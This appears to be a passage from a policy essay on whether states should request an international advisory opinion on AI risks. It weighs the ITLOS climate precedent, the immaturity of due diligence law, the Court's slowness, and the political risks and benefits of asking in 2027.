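A small group of states can keep more control over its request for an opinion by creating its own body to make it. Small island states set up a commission on climate change in 2021, and it requested an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in late 2022. The Tribunal replied in May 2024, over a year before the International Court of Justice did. *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS* points out that the commission, because it had few members, would have had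 more control over its request than Vanuatu, which had to build consensus in the Assembly and presumably make concessions. It also warns that states may shop around for the court they like best.

An AI commission could copy this method only for questions about the law of the sea. It might ask about AI-enabled attacks on ships, ports or undersea cables. The General Assembly is still the only realistic route for a broader question about dangerous AI.

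### Whether to ask now

The strongest argument against asking now is that the Court would have little law on AI to apply. The Assembly recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind" in 1988 and waited more than 34 years before asking the Court for an opinion on it. By then states had concluded three climate treaties and approved decades of scientific reports. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in 2024.

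Lawyers are also still working out the central concept, due diligence. The International Law Commission added it to its programme in 2025 and discussed a first report in 2026. During that discussion Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, called due diligence one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law. Papadaki quotes a concern raised in the report that an endlessly flexible standard could weaken states' compliance instead of strengthening it. The Commission may eventually say how the standard applies to computer networks, which would give the Court much more to work with. But that could take a very long time, since the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention came out of a wider subject it took up in 1978.

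The Court's slowness is also a problem. It gave the climate opinion almost 28 months after the request, and the strike opinion more than 30 months after. At that pace, it would not answer a question adopted in early 2027 until mid-2029, when evidence about particular systems would be badly out of date. The model request reduces this problem, because a standard of care can become more demanding as knowledge improves, but the judges would still have to use an ageing record to decide how dangerous the technology was.

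A request could also hurt its sponsors' cause if they lose. Few politicians read past the operative clause of an opinion, so a narrow answer could become an argument for doing nothing. For example, a finding that states must not "knowingly" allow harmful acts would be accurate but incomplete, and a government could quote it as proof that it need not supervise developers in advance. Even a pending request might delay negotiations. Guterres has asked states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, and a reluctant government could say that talks should wait for the Court.

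A request may not get enough votes in any case. Hofbauer says the political hurdles to such requests are often insurmountable. The United States and Russia were among the eight states that voted against the follow-up to the climate opinion (allAfrica, 2026), and the United States has much more at stake in AI than most countries.

There are good arguments on the other side. As Hofbauer explains, an advisory opinion can clarify states' duties before any state breaks them, and it does not require the consent of a state that would refuse to be sued. Countries that rarely appear in court can also take part. By February 2023, 125 states had addressed the Court in advisory proceedings, compared with 104 in disputes between states. Most countries have no leading AI developer and little influence over the existing ones, so the hearings would be one of the few places where they could insist on an answer.

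The shortage of law on AI is also less of an obstacle than it appears. The Court based much of its climate opinion on general duties that existed before the climate treaties, and it could do something similar for AI, at least for physical damage. A modest finding that states must supervise developers and warn each other would give treaty negotiators a minimum to start from. If states wait until the law is complete, they will need the Court's advice much less.

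A request in early 2027 looks premature, mainly because the United Nations panel has had little time to establish agreed facts. Sponsors could use that year to negotiate the wording in both languages and find out which governments would support it. If the talks Guterres wants produce a treaty, the right question will be about what that treaty means. If the talks fail, the sponsors will have a text ready and a better answer to anyone who says they should have negotiated first. A serious accident might make governments want to request an opinion sooner, but an opinion that takes more than two years would be of little use in an emergency.
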